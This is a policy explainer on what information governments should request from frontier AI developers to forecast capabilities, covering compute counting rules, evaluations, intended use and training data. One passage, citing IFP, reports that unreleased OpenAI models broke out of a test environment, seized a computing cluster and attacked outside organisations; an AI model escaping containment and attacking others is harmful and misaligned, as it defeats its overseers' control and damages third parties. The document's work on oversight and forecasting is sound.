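# What governments should ask AI developers in order to forecast model capabilities: compute, evaluations, intended function and training data

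## Why governments ask developers for information about future models

AI capability forecasting is the attempt to estimate what an AI model will be able to do before it exists, or before anyone outside the company building it has used it. It mostly concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Few organisations build them. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, found that companies produced over 90% of the notable models of 2025, and that OpenAI, Google and Alibaba alone accounted for 42 of the 95. These developers know a great deal about a new model months before the public sees it. To forecast its capabilities as well as the developer can, a government needs information that only the developer has, chiefly how much computation went into training, how the model scores on tests,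 what the company intends it to do and what data it was trained on.

### How developers build a frontier model

A developer starts work on a model by gathering data. It crawls the web, uses public datasets, licenses material from publishers, draws on what people type into its products, pays workers to write new material and generates more with other models. Staff then filter the collection and remove duplicates. By the end they know the dataset's size, its sources and roughly what mix of languages and subjects it holds. They also have a budget for the training run, since they need one to reserve so many chips for so long.

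Pretraining comes next. In this first stage of training, the model learns to predict large amounts of text or other data, and for most models this stage has used most of the computation. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. *Estimation*, a guide from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, uses the example of ImageGPT, a 2020 OpenAI model. Training it took the equivalent of one V100 chip working for roughly 2,500 days. A V100 can perform up to 125 trillion operations a second, real training runs reach perhaps 30% of that, and a day has 86,400 seconds. Multiplying these four numbers gives about 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about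 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 60,000 times as much.

Stanford HAI reports that leading models now train for more than 100 days, and Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Epoch AI expects training runs to reach nine months around 2027, and runs longer than that to stop making economic sense. A developer can therefore know how much compute it plans to use for a model most of a year before the model is trained.

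Developers commit to such runs partly because they can predict some of the result. A scaling law is a fitted formula relating training inputs, such as compute or data, to a model's error or test score. If a company trains several small models and finds that every tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by a tenth, the formula implies that a model trained with 100 times the compute of the largest one will make 81% as many errors as that model. Real scaling laws are more complicated, and they work best within one family of models built in the same way. Epoch AI notes that compute predicts benchmark scores less well when the data or methods differ, though compute and scores remain correlated.

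Post-training follows pretraining and shapes what the model does. Much of it is reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can score, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. The company has to choose those tasks, so by this stage it has a working list of the abilities it is trying to produce.

The developer also runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can or tends to do. A benchmark is a fixed, repeatable evaluation with a score. For example, a model that answers 430 of 500 questions correctly gets 86%, and the next model gets the same questions. Companies test partly trained versions as well as the finished model, so they can have the first scores well before training ends.

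Developers then use many models inside the company, which is called internal deployment. This may happen long before public release, or without one. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers increasingly use highly capable models this way to automate AI research itself, with little outside oversight. Through internal use, staff learn what a model is good for in daily work, which benchmark scores indicate only roughly. Release also often happens in stages. Google, for instance, describes a sequence that may run from internal testing to trusted outside testers, then to a small share of users and finally to everyone else. A government that relies on public announcements usually learns about a model at the last stage.

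### Where the idea of asking came from

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) made an early case for government monitoring that did not involve asking companies for private information. They observed that AI kept catching governments off guard, as it had with facial recognition and deepfakes. The techniques behind both had been in research and development for well over a decade, so officials could have followed them. Instead, governments convened experts now and then, which Whittlestone and Clark thought too slow and too ad hoc.

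As a remedy, they proposed a standing capacity to measure AI. This would include tracking benchmark results and publications, as well as inputs such as compute, data and funding, which they thought could sometimes give earlier warning of important progress than performance scores. They cited scaling laws, then a recent finding, as a sign that some future progress was predictable, and compared them with Moore's law, which had let policymakers plan around the price of computation years ahead.

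The monitoring that Whittlestone and Clark proposed relied mainly on open sources. For example, an analyst would read research papers and work out from them how much compute was used. Whittlestone and Clark said in a footnote that governments should not seek more access to corporate information than an ordinary customer could get, although they allowed for some confidential exchange about security threats.

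The plan therefore depended on developers continuing to publish, and they soon published less. OpenAI described GPT-3 in a long research paper in 2020. In 2023, it left the architecture and training compute out of its technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) reports that documentation of the later GPT models is scattered across system cards (a developer's notes on a model's safety and capabilities), launch posts and product pages.

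In 2023 Mulani and Whittlestone, in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, drew the obvious conclusion: if the facts were no longer in the papers, the government should ask for them. They proposed a voluntary pilot in which leading developers would file training run reports with the UK's Office for Artificial Intelligence. A training run report is a developer's filing about one training run, updated before, during and after training. Theirs had two parts:

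- **Compute:** the number of operations, the training time, the number and type of chips, how the chips are networked, and where they are and who provides them.
- **Capability evaluations:** the model's intended uses, its benchmark scores on the tasks it should perform, and a full account of the other tests run on it, including tests for dangerous abilities such as cyberattack.

Under the proposal, developers would submit a first version at least a month before training and another at least a month before release, if possible. The proposal did not list training data as a separate item, and it gave the government no power to compel anyone. The proposed team consisted of a policy manager and two technical experts.

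Mulani and Whittlestone gave three reasons why a separate reporting scheme would still be useful, even though the UK government had secured pledges of "early access" to models from three leading labs that same week. First, a report can include results from evaluations that the government lacks the skill or capacity to run. Second, it contains facts that nobody can learn by using a model, most clearly the amount of training compute, which can't be reliably found by questioning a chatbot. Third, it arrives while the model is still in training. The third reason matters most for forecasting, because access to a finished model can only reveal what has already happened.

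Giving governments this information carries risks. Sensitive details might leak to competitors, and a company that expects trouble from a bad result may stop running the test. The proposed safeguards were limiting access to a small group of cleared readers and giving assurances about how officials could use the information, possibly including protection from liability. Neither safeguard has been easy to settle since.

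### What outsiders can see now

The best-known measure of public disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team from Stanford, Princeton and other universities has produced since 2023. It scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses the compute used in its final training run. The third and latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gave 13 companies an average of 40.69 out of 100, compared with averages of 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023.

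Companies scored lowest on the inputs that matter most to a forecaster. The table shows the percentage of indicators each company satisfied in four areas. "Data acquisition" covers where the data came from and how the company got it. "Data properties" covers the data's size and make-up, and "capabilities" covers the test results and the abilities the company trained for.

| Company | Compute | Data acquisition | Data properties | Capabilities |
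|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 8 | 0 | 25 |
| Anthropic | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Google | 11 | 33 | 0 | 25 |
| xAI | 11 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Meta | 22 | 33 | 20 | 50 |
| DeepSeek | 44 | 17 | 20 | 50 |
| IBM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| Average of all 13 | 26 | 31 | 15 | 40 |

Only IBM and Writer, a company selling AI to businesses, disclosed how much compute their final training run used. According to Wan and colleagues, the developers whose models are thought to have used the most compute reveal the least. They take IBM's score as evidence that developers could disclose more if they chose to, which is partly true. But IBM put the total cost of Granite 3 8B at $10 million, and a company at that scale gives away much less to its rivals by publishing its figures than OpenAI or Google would. Wan and colleagues also acknowledge the competitive value of compute and the copyright lawsuits that make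 companies wary of discussing data.

The fall from 58 to 41 somewhat overstates the change, because the team changed all but nine of the 100 questions for 2025, often making them stricter. Particular cases are better evidence of retreat. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published a compute figure of 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 and no figure in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* records that Meta issued no technical report for Llama 4, and that Google released its report for Gemini 2.5 late enough to draw scrutiny from British lawmakers.

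The Index also offers a small test of whether asking developers for information works. In 2024 the team asked companies to file reports instead of relying only on public documents, and companies made new information public on 16.6 indicators on average. A year later, the share of companies agreeing to file had fallen from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Voluntary requests can evidently get answers, but companies may not keep agreeing to them.

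Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are only a partial exception. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applied 24 of the Index's indicators to 41 open releases. Disclosure fell in 11 of 24 comparisons between one release and the next in the same family, and rose in six. Of the 41 releases, 37 disclosed the size of their training data, but only two met the requirement for disclosing the compute used in the final training run. Some of the reports that failed this requirement gave chip-hours or a compute budget without enough detail to satisfy it, and an analyst can often estimate compute from these partial figures.

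Epoch AI does this kind of reconstruction for the whole field. Its list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 entries. Only one figure, for Inflection-2, comes directly from the developer's announcement. Epoch AI rates nine estimates as high-precision, mostly because the developer had published the model's size and the amount of training data, from which compute can be calculated. It rates another 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. For eight of the speculative entries, it gives no number, only reasons for thinking that the model passed the threshold.

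Several of the low-precision figures are estimates that Epoch AI made from a model's benchmark scores, based on how much compute other models needed to reach those scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A worse problem for forecasters is that these estimates cannot serve as evidence of how compute affects benchmark scores, because they are derived from those scores. Epoch AI advises leaving them out of that analysis.

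By August 2026, outsiders could no longer estimate compute for the newest closed models, although the AI Index describes it as something they can still estimate when companies withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined 62 systems, relying mainly on Epoch AI's values, and found compute estimates for all 35 open-weight systems but only eight of the 27 closed ones. None of the sample's closed models from 2026 had an estimate. Costa chose the systems for a particular analysis, so the proportions may not hold for the whole industry, but the sample includes important recent models.

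Costa originally aimed to relate compute to capability, measured as a time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task. The evaluation group METR publishes such measurements. Only seven of the 62 systems had both a time horizon and a compute estimate, so any public trend relating the two rests on seven data points, none of them from an open-weight model.

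Outsiders know even less about models that companies never release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identifies this as a gap in public and policymaker knowledge, but accepts that some secrecy is necessary to protect trade secrets. Protecting trade secrets is a reason to limit who reads the information, but a weaker reason to withhold it from a government office that can keep it confidential. Some developers expressed this view at the time of GPT-4, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted governments to have "much more insight" into companies training the most capable models.

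### Forecasting capability and judging safety

An official may ask a developer for "information about capabilities" either to decide whether a particular model is safe enough to release or use, or to estimate what models will be able to do in six months or two years. These purposes overlap, but a request designed for one will often work poorly for the other.

To judge a finished model, an official needs the model itself or good tests of it. The official has to find out whether its safeguards hold up against someone trying to break them, how well the company protects it from theft, and who will have access to it. Knowing the training compute helps little with any of this. A forecaster can do without most of the detail about safeguards but needs the same few facts about many successive models, measured the same way each time, because even an accurate compute figure for one model can't show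 a trend.

Evaluation results are useful for both safety decisions and forecasting. For a safety decision, testers should push the model as hard as they can to find the worst it could do. Forecasters care more that this year's test matches last year's, and they will want the mediocre scores as well as the impressive ones. Of the four categories that Charnock and colleagues propose for internal deployments, capabilities and usage help with forecasting, while safety mitigations and governance bear mainly on whether the deployment is safe.

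Safety reviews and forecasts also differ in timing. A safety review can wait until there is a model to test, provided it finishes before anyone relies on that model. A forecast is most useful before training begins, when the only facts available are the budget, the dataset and the plan. If a company trains and tests a model but then shelves it, there is no release decision to review, but the model's compute and test scores are as useful for predicting the next model as those of a released one.

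## Choosing the forecast and the information it needs

It is easier for an official to start with a decision the government has to make and work back to the facts that bear on it, because starting with what developers could report will produce a very long list. The official should write down the decision, the capability that matters to it, the date the forecast is about, and the lead time, meaning how long the government needs to carry out the decision after making it.

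Governments can also ask for reports that they have no means of acting on. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) criticizes the reporting duties in the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act for this. The duties are written for a recipient who can trace, contain and repair whatever a developer reports, and the paper argues that no such recipient exists.

### A worked example

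For example, a national cyber agency might want warning of a model that can find and exploit software flaws unaided, so that it can decide whether to make hospitals and power companies replace systems that no longer receive security updates. If the replacement takes six months, the agency needs six months' lead time, and even an accurate forecast is too late if it arrives only two months ahead.

Whether a model "can find and exploit software flaws unaided" is too vague to forecast, because two people could watch the same model and disagree. Naming a test removes most of the vagueness. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than AISI's earlier range and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026)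 reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

For the best models, then, the agency's question already has an answer. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments, as Zorz reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). What remains uncertain is who will have the capability next. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for its tests, and the public gets them switched on. Safeguards protect much less in an open-weight model, because users can easily train them away, as McKernon, Glasser and colleagues note in *AI Model Registries* (2024). A better question for the agency in December 2026 is therefore:

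> Will AISI report by 30 June 2027 that an open-weight model has solved Zero Energy without human help in at least five of ten runs?

This question specifies the test, the judge, the date, the pass mark and the kind of model. It still needs a limit on how much computation the model may use in each run, since a model that fails with a small allowance can pass with a larger one. It also needs a rule for what happens if AISI tests no open-weight model in time. Counting that as a "no" would reward forecasters for guessing that nobody would run the test, so the agency should either run it or declare the question void. If the agency repeats the question each month and moves the date forward, it will always have a forecast about six months ahead.

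The agency should also choose in advance the probability at which it will act. Suppose the replacement programme costs £100 million and would prevent £500 million of damage if such a model appeared. The programme is worth starting once the chance of the model appearing exceeds one in five.

The faster models improve, the earlier the warning sign governments need to watch for. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon of frontier models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend by a wide margin. Once a model reaches 60% of the dangerous time horizon, governments have about six months before models reach the full horizon if it doubles every eight months, and about three and a half if it doubles every 4.7 months.

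For open-weight models, the abilities of the best models can serve as the early sign. AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by six to ten months on cyber tasks, and later measured a smaller gap. Counting from the Zero Energy announcement on 1 December 2026, a lag of six to ten months would give an open-weight model the same ability between June and October 2027. The count should start when OpenAI's model first had the ability, a date OpenAI is best placed to know. AISI also cautions that open-weight models may not repeat the latest jumps in capability.

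The agency may be unable to question the company that builds the open-weight model. Chinese developers have historically released their models openly, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, estimates that they are about eight months behind American developers. American developers can't say what a Chinese company is planning, but their unreleased models give some idea of what other developers will be able to do later.

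### Five tests for each item

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 ways to track how far AI has taken over AI research, and assesses the feasibility, limitations and sensitivity of each. An official can assess a request for forecasting information in much the same way, using five tests.

1. **Does it change the forecast?** An item is worth requesting if some plausible answer would move the estimate across the line at which the government acts. With the line at 20%, a fact that could move the estimate from 10% to 30% matters, while one that could only move it from 60% to 70% does not.
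2. **Does it arrive before public evidence?** McKernon and colleagues would have developers register a model before they deploy it, which could mean the day before. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, proposes sharing information before training starts, which gives months of notice.
3. **Does the developer already hold it?** Copying a number from an internal document takes little time, whereas a new measurement may take a team of engineers. Belfield argues that companies will already hold everything on the list, because they have to plan such an expensive training run in detail.
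4. **Can anyone check it?** McKernon and colleagues would require compute figures to fall within 10% of an independent assessment. No such tolerance is possible for a phrase like "general-purpose assistant".
5. **What would a leak cost?** Governments do lose sensitive data. McKernon and colleagues cite the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, which affected 22.1 million records. It is safer to assume that a report might leak and to leave out details that would do serious damage and add little to the forecast.

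### What the published lists include

Five published lists show what information researchers have thought worth requesting. Two are Mulani and Whittlestone's proposal and the registry plan by McKernon and colleagues. A third, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), concerns safety reporting and has several authors from Google DeepMind. Belfield's list grew out of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made in Seoul in 2024. IFP published its list in August 2026 to help policymakers follow the automation of AI research. The table leaves out items about safeguards, incidents and company governance.

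| Item | Mulani and Whittlestone | Kolt and colleagues | McKernon and colleagues | Belfield | IFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Total | Current and upcoming runs | Total, including post-training | Expected total | Split by activity |
| Chips and data centres | Number, type, networking, location, provider | Hardware, provider, location | Capacity, provider, chip numbers | Location, owner, capacity, energy source | None |
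| Training dates | Duration only | None | None | Expected start and end | None |
| Size and architecture | None | Architecture | Both | None | None |
| Evaluation results | All tests run | Safety tests, dangerous abilities | Any tests the developer ran | Expected capability, testing plans | Scores on long, messy and research tasks |
| Internal models compared with public ones | None | None | None | None | Difference in scores |
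| Intended function | Intended uses | Expected uses, reward functions | A few sentences | None | Tasks given to AI inside the company |
| Training data | None | Collection, filtering, human feedback | Amount and broad types | Description of pretraining data | What data the company uses |
| Sources of progress | None | None | None | None | Share due to each cause |
| Timing | Before, during and after training | Left open | Before release, then twice a year | Before training | No schedule |
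| Readers | Small government team | Government, with some items shared more widely | Government | Public or home government | Public |

All five lists include compute and some measure of capability. This agreement is weaker evidence than five independent opinions would be, because the authors belong to a small circle. Two of Kolt's co-authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which published Mulani and Whittlestone's proposal, and Kolt's paper acknowledges comments from Mulani.

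The lists differ most over hardware and data. McKernon and colleagues advise against collecting the location of data centres because it could help someone plan an attack or sabotage. Belfield replies that the largest sites are becoming obvious anyway, partly because their power supplies are visible in satellite images. McKernon and colleagues include data provenance in their summary, but in their detailed recommendation they advise leaving out data sources and copyright status at first, since developers might resist strongly enough to delay the whole registry.

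Of the three things IFP's list adds to the older ones, the most useful for forecasting is compute split by activity, such as pretraining, reinforcement learning, experiments and serving customers. McKernon and colleagues would include post-training compute, but only as part of a single total. Suppose two models each took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and reinforcement learning accounted for 2% of one total and 40% of the other. The second model's developer used twenty times as much compute for reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding. It also has less room to scale this up, because a tenfold increase from 40% would require far more computing capacity. Most of the older lists date from before reasoning models appeared in late 2024, which may explain why they don't separate reinforcement learning from pretraining.

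IFP also wants companies to break down the sources of their progress, measured in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. The breakdown would show how much of an improvement came from pretraining, post-training, better algorithms, better data, learning from another model's outputs, or the software tools around the model. A forecaster could then judge whether each source is likely to continue. Because these sources interact, developers may not know the breakdown precisely, so this item does less well on the criterion that the company already has the information.

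The third addition is the difference in scores between a company's internal models and its public ones. IFP recounts that in July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face. That was strong evidence about cyber capability, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose it. Public and private evidence can also conflict. Anthropic's testing suggested that its Mythos models had started a faster trend, while Epoch AI's public benchmarking showed no acceleration as of August 2026.

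IFP drew partly on *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that found existing evidence insufficient for forecasting the automation of AI research. IFP recommends that companies publish the information voluntarily and opposes a legal mandate. Chan and colleagues would rather have companies confidentially report how they divide their compute, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Industry totals would protect each company, but they would hide a sudden change by one developer, which is often what a forecaster most wants to see.

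### A provisional ranking

For the cyber agency's question, evaluation results are the most useful of the four kinds of information, followed by training compute, intended function and training data.

Evaluation results come first because they are closest to what the agency wants to predict. They are also easy to supply. Charnock and colleagues note that developers already report scores on RE-Bench (AI research) and SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) when they release a model. They suggest reporting internal models' scores after every major update or every 90 days, whichever is sooner. Chan and colleagues rate the sensitivity of such scores as low but warn that companies may leave out weak results. A government with access to the model can check a score by repeating the test.

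However, a test becomes less informative once models reach the top score. Chan and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.6 had done so on all of Anthropic's cyber evaluations. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that benchmark scores are hard to translate into levels of risk. Both problems are reasons to ask for results on a difficult test that the agency has already tied to its decision, and to ask how far the model got if it failed. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy would be more informative if the agency knew whether the model had stopped at the first step or the last.

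Developers can report training compute earliest, and others can check the figure. It ranks second here because it indicates general ability better than it indicates a particular skill, such as breaking into networks. For a forecast two years ahead, it would rank first because there would be no model to test yet. A leak before release would harm the developer. Belfield notes that competitors could use the figure to estimate a company's costs and its model's performance.

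Developers can easily report a model's intended function. Kolt and colleagues suggest asking whether a developer intends a model for offensive or defensive cyber work. A "yes" should raise the agency's estimate of the model's cyber capabilities, but a "no" should lower it only slightly, because models often have abilities that their developers did not aim for. The answer is also hard to check unless the developer backs it with concrete details, such as which tasks it rewards in training, and those would be valuable to a competitor.

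Training data ranks last for this question. Every leading developer trains on large amounts of computer code, so a general description of the data would barely distinguish one company from another. A biosecurity agency should rank training data much higher. IFP cites research in which developers removed a tiny fraction of the training data and produced a generally capable model that lacked strong abilities in a targeted field, such as dangerous virology. A biological forecast could change completely depending on whether a company has done this. Details about data sources are among the most damaging information to leak, so it is better to ask first for the amount and broad types of data.

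### How long the list should be

*The Closing Window* proposes a minimum of three items: capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles. A short list has practical advantages. Mulani and Whittlestone warn that mandatory or redundant requests may reduce the amount and quality of what companies share, and they want developers to report to a single body so that several offices don't ask for the same thing. A short list also suits a small government team, which could easily miss the important figure in a hundred-page filing. Mulani and Whittlestone planned for a team of three, whereas IFP wants CAISI, the US body that evaluates AI models, to have 184 people and at least $84 million a year.

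With a longer list, officials can check items against each other. Belfield observes that training dates, compute, dataset size and expected capability should be in proportion, and that a mismatch gives officials a reason to ask more. Suppose a developer reports a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips over 100 days. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% of that speed, the total should be about 3.5 × 10^26. Officials who had only the compute figure would miss this gap. The company may have used some of the chips for other work, or it may have left part of the training out of its report.

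Extra items help officials find mistakes more than lies, since a company that wants to mislead can make its own figures agree. An item that can be checked against evidence outside the company, such as a data centre's power supply, is therefore more useful as a check than another of the company's own figures. For most governments the best compromise is a short list for every frontier model, with one supporting item for each main figure, such as chip numbers and dates alongside compute, or test settings alongside a score. Officials can keep the longer list for cases where the answers are inconsistent.

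## Asking for training compute and counting it consistently

An official should set the counting rules before asking developers for a model's training compute. Developers budget for compute and can report it as a single number, but they have to decide which work counts as training the model. Two companies that did identical work could honestly report totals that differ by a factor of three. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing power is easy to measure, report and verify, but that is truer of chips than of a model's total.

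### The two standard counts

The European Commission (2025) describes both standard methods in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips (N), the length of the run in seconds (L), each chip's peak speed (H) and the utilisation (U), which is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice:

> C = N × L × H × U

Suppose a fictional company, Halden, trains a model for 90 days on 100,000 chips. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, and utilisation averages 40%. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the count is:

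> 100,000 × 7,776,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

The architecture-based method needs only the number of parameters (P), which are the numbers that training adjusts, and the number of tokens (D), which are pieces of text about the length of a short word:

> C ≈ 6 × P × D

Halden's model uses 10^12 parameters for each token and processes 5.2 × 10^13 tokens during training:

> 6 × 10^12 × 5.2 × 10^13 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

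Six is roughly the number of operations each parameter takes part in for each token. Predicting the next token takes two, because the computer multiplies a value by the parameter and adds the result to a running sum. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, because the computer has to trace the error back both to the parameters and to the values passing between the model's layers.

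The hardware-based count uses chip numbers and dates from the data centre, while the architecture-based count uses parameters and tokens from the model's design. If Halden forgot a month of training in one count, the two would no longer match. However, many developers calculate utilisation by dividing the architecture-based count by what the chips could have done at peak speed, which makes the two counts agree automatically. An official should ask how the company measured utilisation, or do the division and see whether the result is plausible. Halden's chips could have performed 7.8 × 10^26 operations at peak speed, and the architecture-based count of 3.1 × 10^26 is 40% of that, which is normal. A result of 90% would suggest that the company had left out some chips or some days.

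The counts can also differ for innocent reasons. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. Repeating the whole prediction step raises the operations per parameter from six to eight, so a count taken from the chips could be a third higher. The Commission excludes this repeated work.

The formula also ignores attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the others in the text it is reading. The omission hardly matters for short texts. The 2020 scaling-law paper that the Commission cites gives an approximation by which attention adds about 4% to the count for a model that represents each token with 16,000 numbers and reads 8,000 tokens at a time, and roughly doubles the count at 200,000 tokens.

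### Inputs that developers can read differently

"Tokens" could mean the size of the dataset or the amount of text the model processed. One of the Commission's examples is a model trained on 164 passes over a dataset of 61 billion tokens, or about 10 trillion tokens in total. A developer who reported the size of the dataset would give a figure 164 times too small.

"Parameters" is ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many specialised parts, because it could mean the total or the number used per token. If Halden's model has 8 trillion parameters in total and uses one trillion per token, entering the total would give 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times too many. The Commission offers the 6 × P × D shortcut only for some dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. For other designs, a developer can calculate the operations in one full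 pass through the model and multiply by the number of passes. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, also describes complex architectures as a challenge and calls for standard methods.

Chips run faster on less precise numbers. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers can typically perform about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. The Commission counts an operation the same at any precision. Halden would report about half its true total if it trained with 8-bit numbers, measured utilisation against the 8-bit peak speed, and then put the 16-bit peak speed into the formula.

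### What a single total hides

So far Halden has counted only pretraining. Suppose that the model then generated 30 trillion tokens of attempts at its tasks during reinforcement learning, and Halden trained it on 5 trillion of those tokens. Generating each token takes two operations per parameter, so the attempts used 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and training on the 5 trillion tokens used another 3 × 10^25. If Halden applied 6 × P × D only to the tokens it trained on, it would miss two-thirds of the compute used in reinforcement learning.

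Halden also had a larger "teacher" model write training data for the new one, a form of distillation, and threw most of this text away. The Commission would count the compute used to generate all of it, so if a company generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 goes into the total. The Commission leaves out synthetic data that anyone can access, because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data.

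Training the teacher took more compute than pretraining the new model, and counting rules differ most on whether to include it. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count it. They cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million, a figure that left out the cost of its teacher, DeepSeek-R1. The case is more complicated than they suggest, because DeepSeek built the published R1 on V3's own pretrained base, so adding the two totals would count the same pretraining twice. Asking for each teacher's name and compute separately is safer than asking for a combined total.

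Finally, Halden abandoned one large run and tested many ideas on small models. The table shows the compute Halden would report under three sets of rules, in units of 10^26 FLOP.

| Halden's work | Pretraining only | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Writing synthetic data | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
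| Training the teacher | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Abandoned run | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Experiments on small models | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Total | 3.1 | 4.6 | 10.5 |

Halden could honestly report any of these totals. But if it reported 3.1 this year and a rival that had done the same work reported 10.5, a forecaster would conclude that the rival was far ahead. If Halden changed its counting rule between models, the forecaster would see a jump in compute that never happened.

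### Seven accounting principles and the Commission's rules

Casper and colleagues wrote their principles for laws that apply only above a certain cost or amount of compute. Such laws give companies a reason to report low figures.

1. Count all the technical costs and compute that go into developing a model. Otherwise a company can move work into an exempt activity, such as training a teacher, or train several versions and report only the one it keeps.
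2. Leave out free, open resources made by others, because their compute is often untraceable. A company could exploit this by publishing its own half-finished model and then building on it, so regulators may want to count anything the same developer released in roughly the previous six months.
3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that companies have no reason to skimp on it. To stop them from relabelling other work as safety, they should have to justify each exemption in a form that an auditor can check.
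4. Accept reasonable estimates where nobody has exact figures. A company that pays to use another firm's model can estimate the compute from the price.
5. Require an itemised report that explains the estimates and exemptions, so that companies can't bury them in a total.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute. Machine-written data is cheap but takes a lot of compute, while human-written data is expensive and takes none, so a company could slip under a single threshold by switching from one to the other.
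7. Update the thresholds and standards regularly, perhaps every three or six months, because methods change.

Itemised reporting is the most useful of these for a forecaster. Once Halden reports each row of the table, anyone can add up the rows they want, and officials in different countries don't need to agree on what the total includes. Itemising also makes the safety exemption unnecessary for forecasting, since safety work can have its own row.

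The European Commission starts from a similarly broad rule, that providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, but it allows wider exceptions. Providers can leave out compute used for evaluations, for training teacher models and reward models (which score another model's answers), and for research that helps only through the lessons people draw from it. Casper and colleagues criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for recommending that companies leave out discarded versions and repeated calculations. The same criticism applies to some of the Commission's exceptions.

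The Commission is stricter about models built from earlier models. If a company starts from existing weights (a model's trained parameters), the compute behind those weights goes into the total, apparently even if the company downloaded them for free. Casper and colleagues would usually leave out the compute behind a free download from another developer. A forecaster needs both figures, because a model that starts from a strong base and adds 10^25 FLOP will be much more capable than one trained from scratch with 10^25 FLOP.

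The Commission also has a narrower definition for models outside the AI Act's "systemic risk" category, which counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. A small model's figure may therefore not be comparable with a frontier model's.

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the rules are not legally binding but will guide enforcement. Many developers will therefore already have a figure calculated this way, so it makes sense to accept it as a starting point. But the permitted error of 30% either way is too large for forecasting. If a company reports that compute doubled from one model to the next and each figure is off by up to 30%, the true increase could be anywhere from 8% to 270%. Much of this error would cancel out if the company used the same method both times, so governments have good reason to ask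 which method it used for each model.

### How a company divides its compute

Even an itemised report on one model leaves out work that isn't tied to a specific model. A newer kind of request covers everything a company does with its chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposed it as a way for companies to prove that they were slowing down AI development. The same information would also help explain how fast companies are progressing. For example, METR attributed 80% of a recent speed-up in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share falls below half once growth in research compute is accounted for. Regular reports on how companies divide their compute would make such disputes easier to settle.

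*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could produce the split. The company would log the chip type, time and chip-hours of every job on its chips, plus details that depend on the kind of work. Inference means running a trained model.

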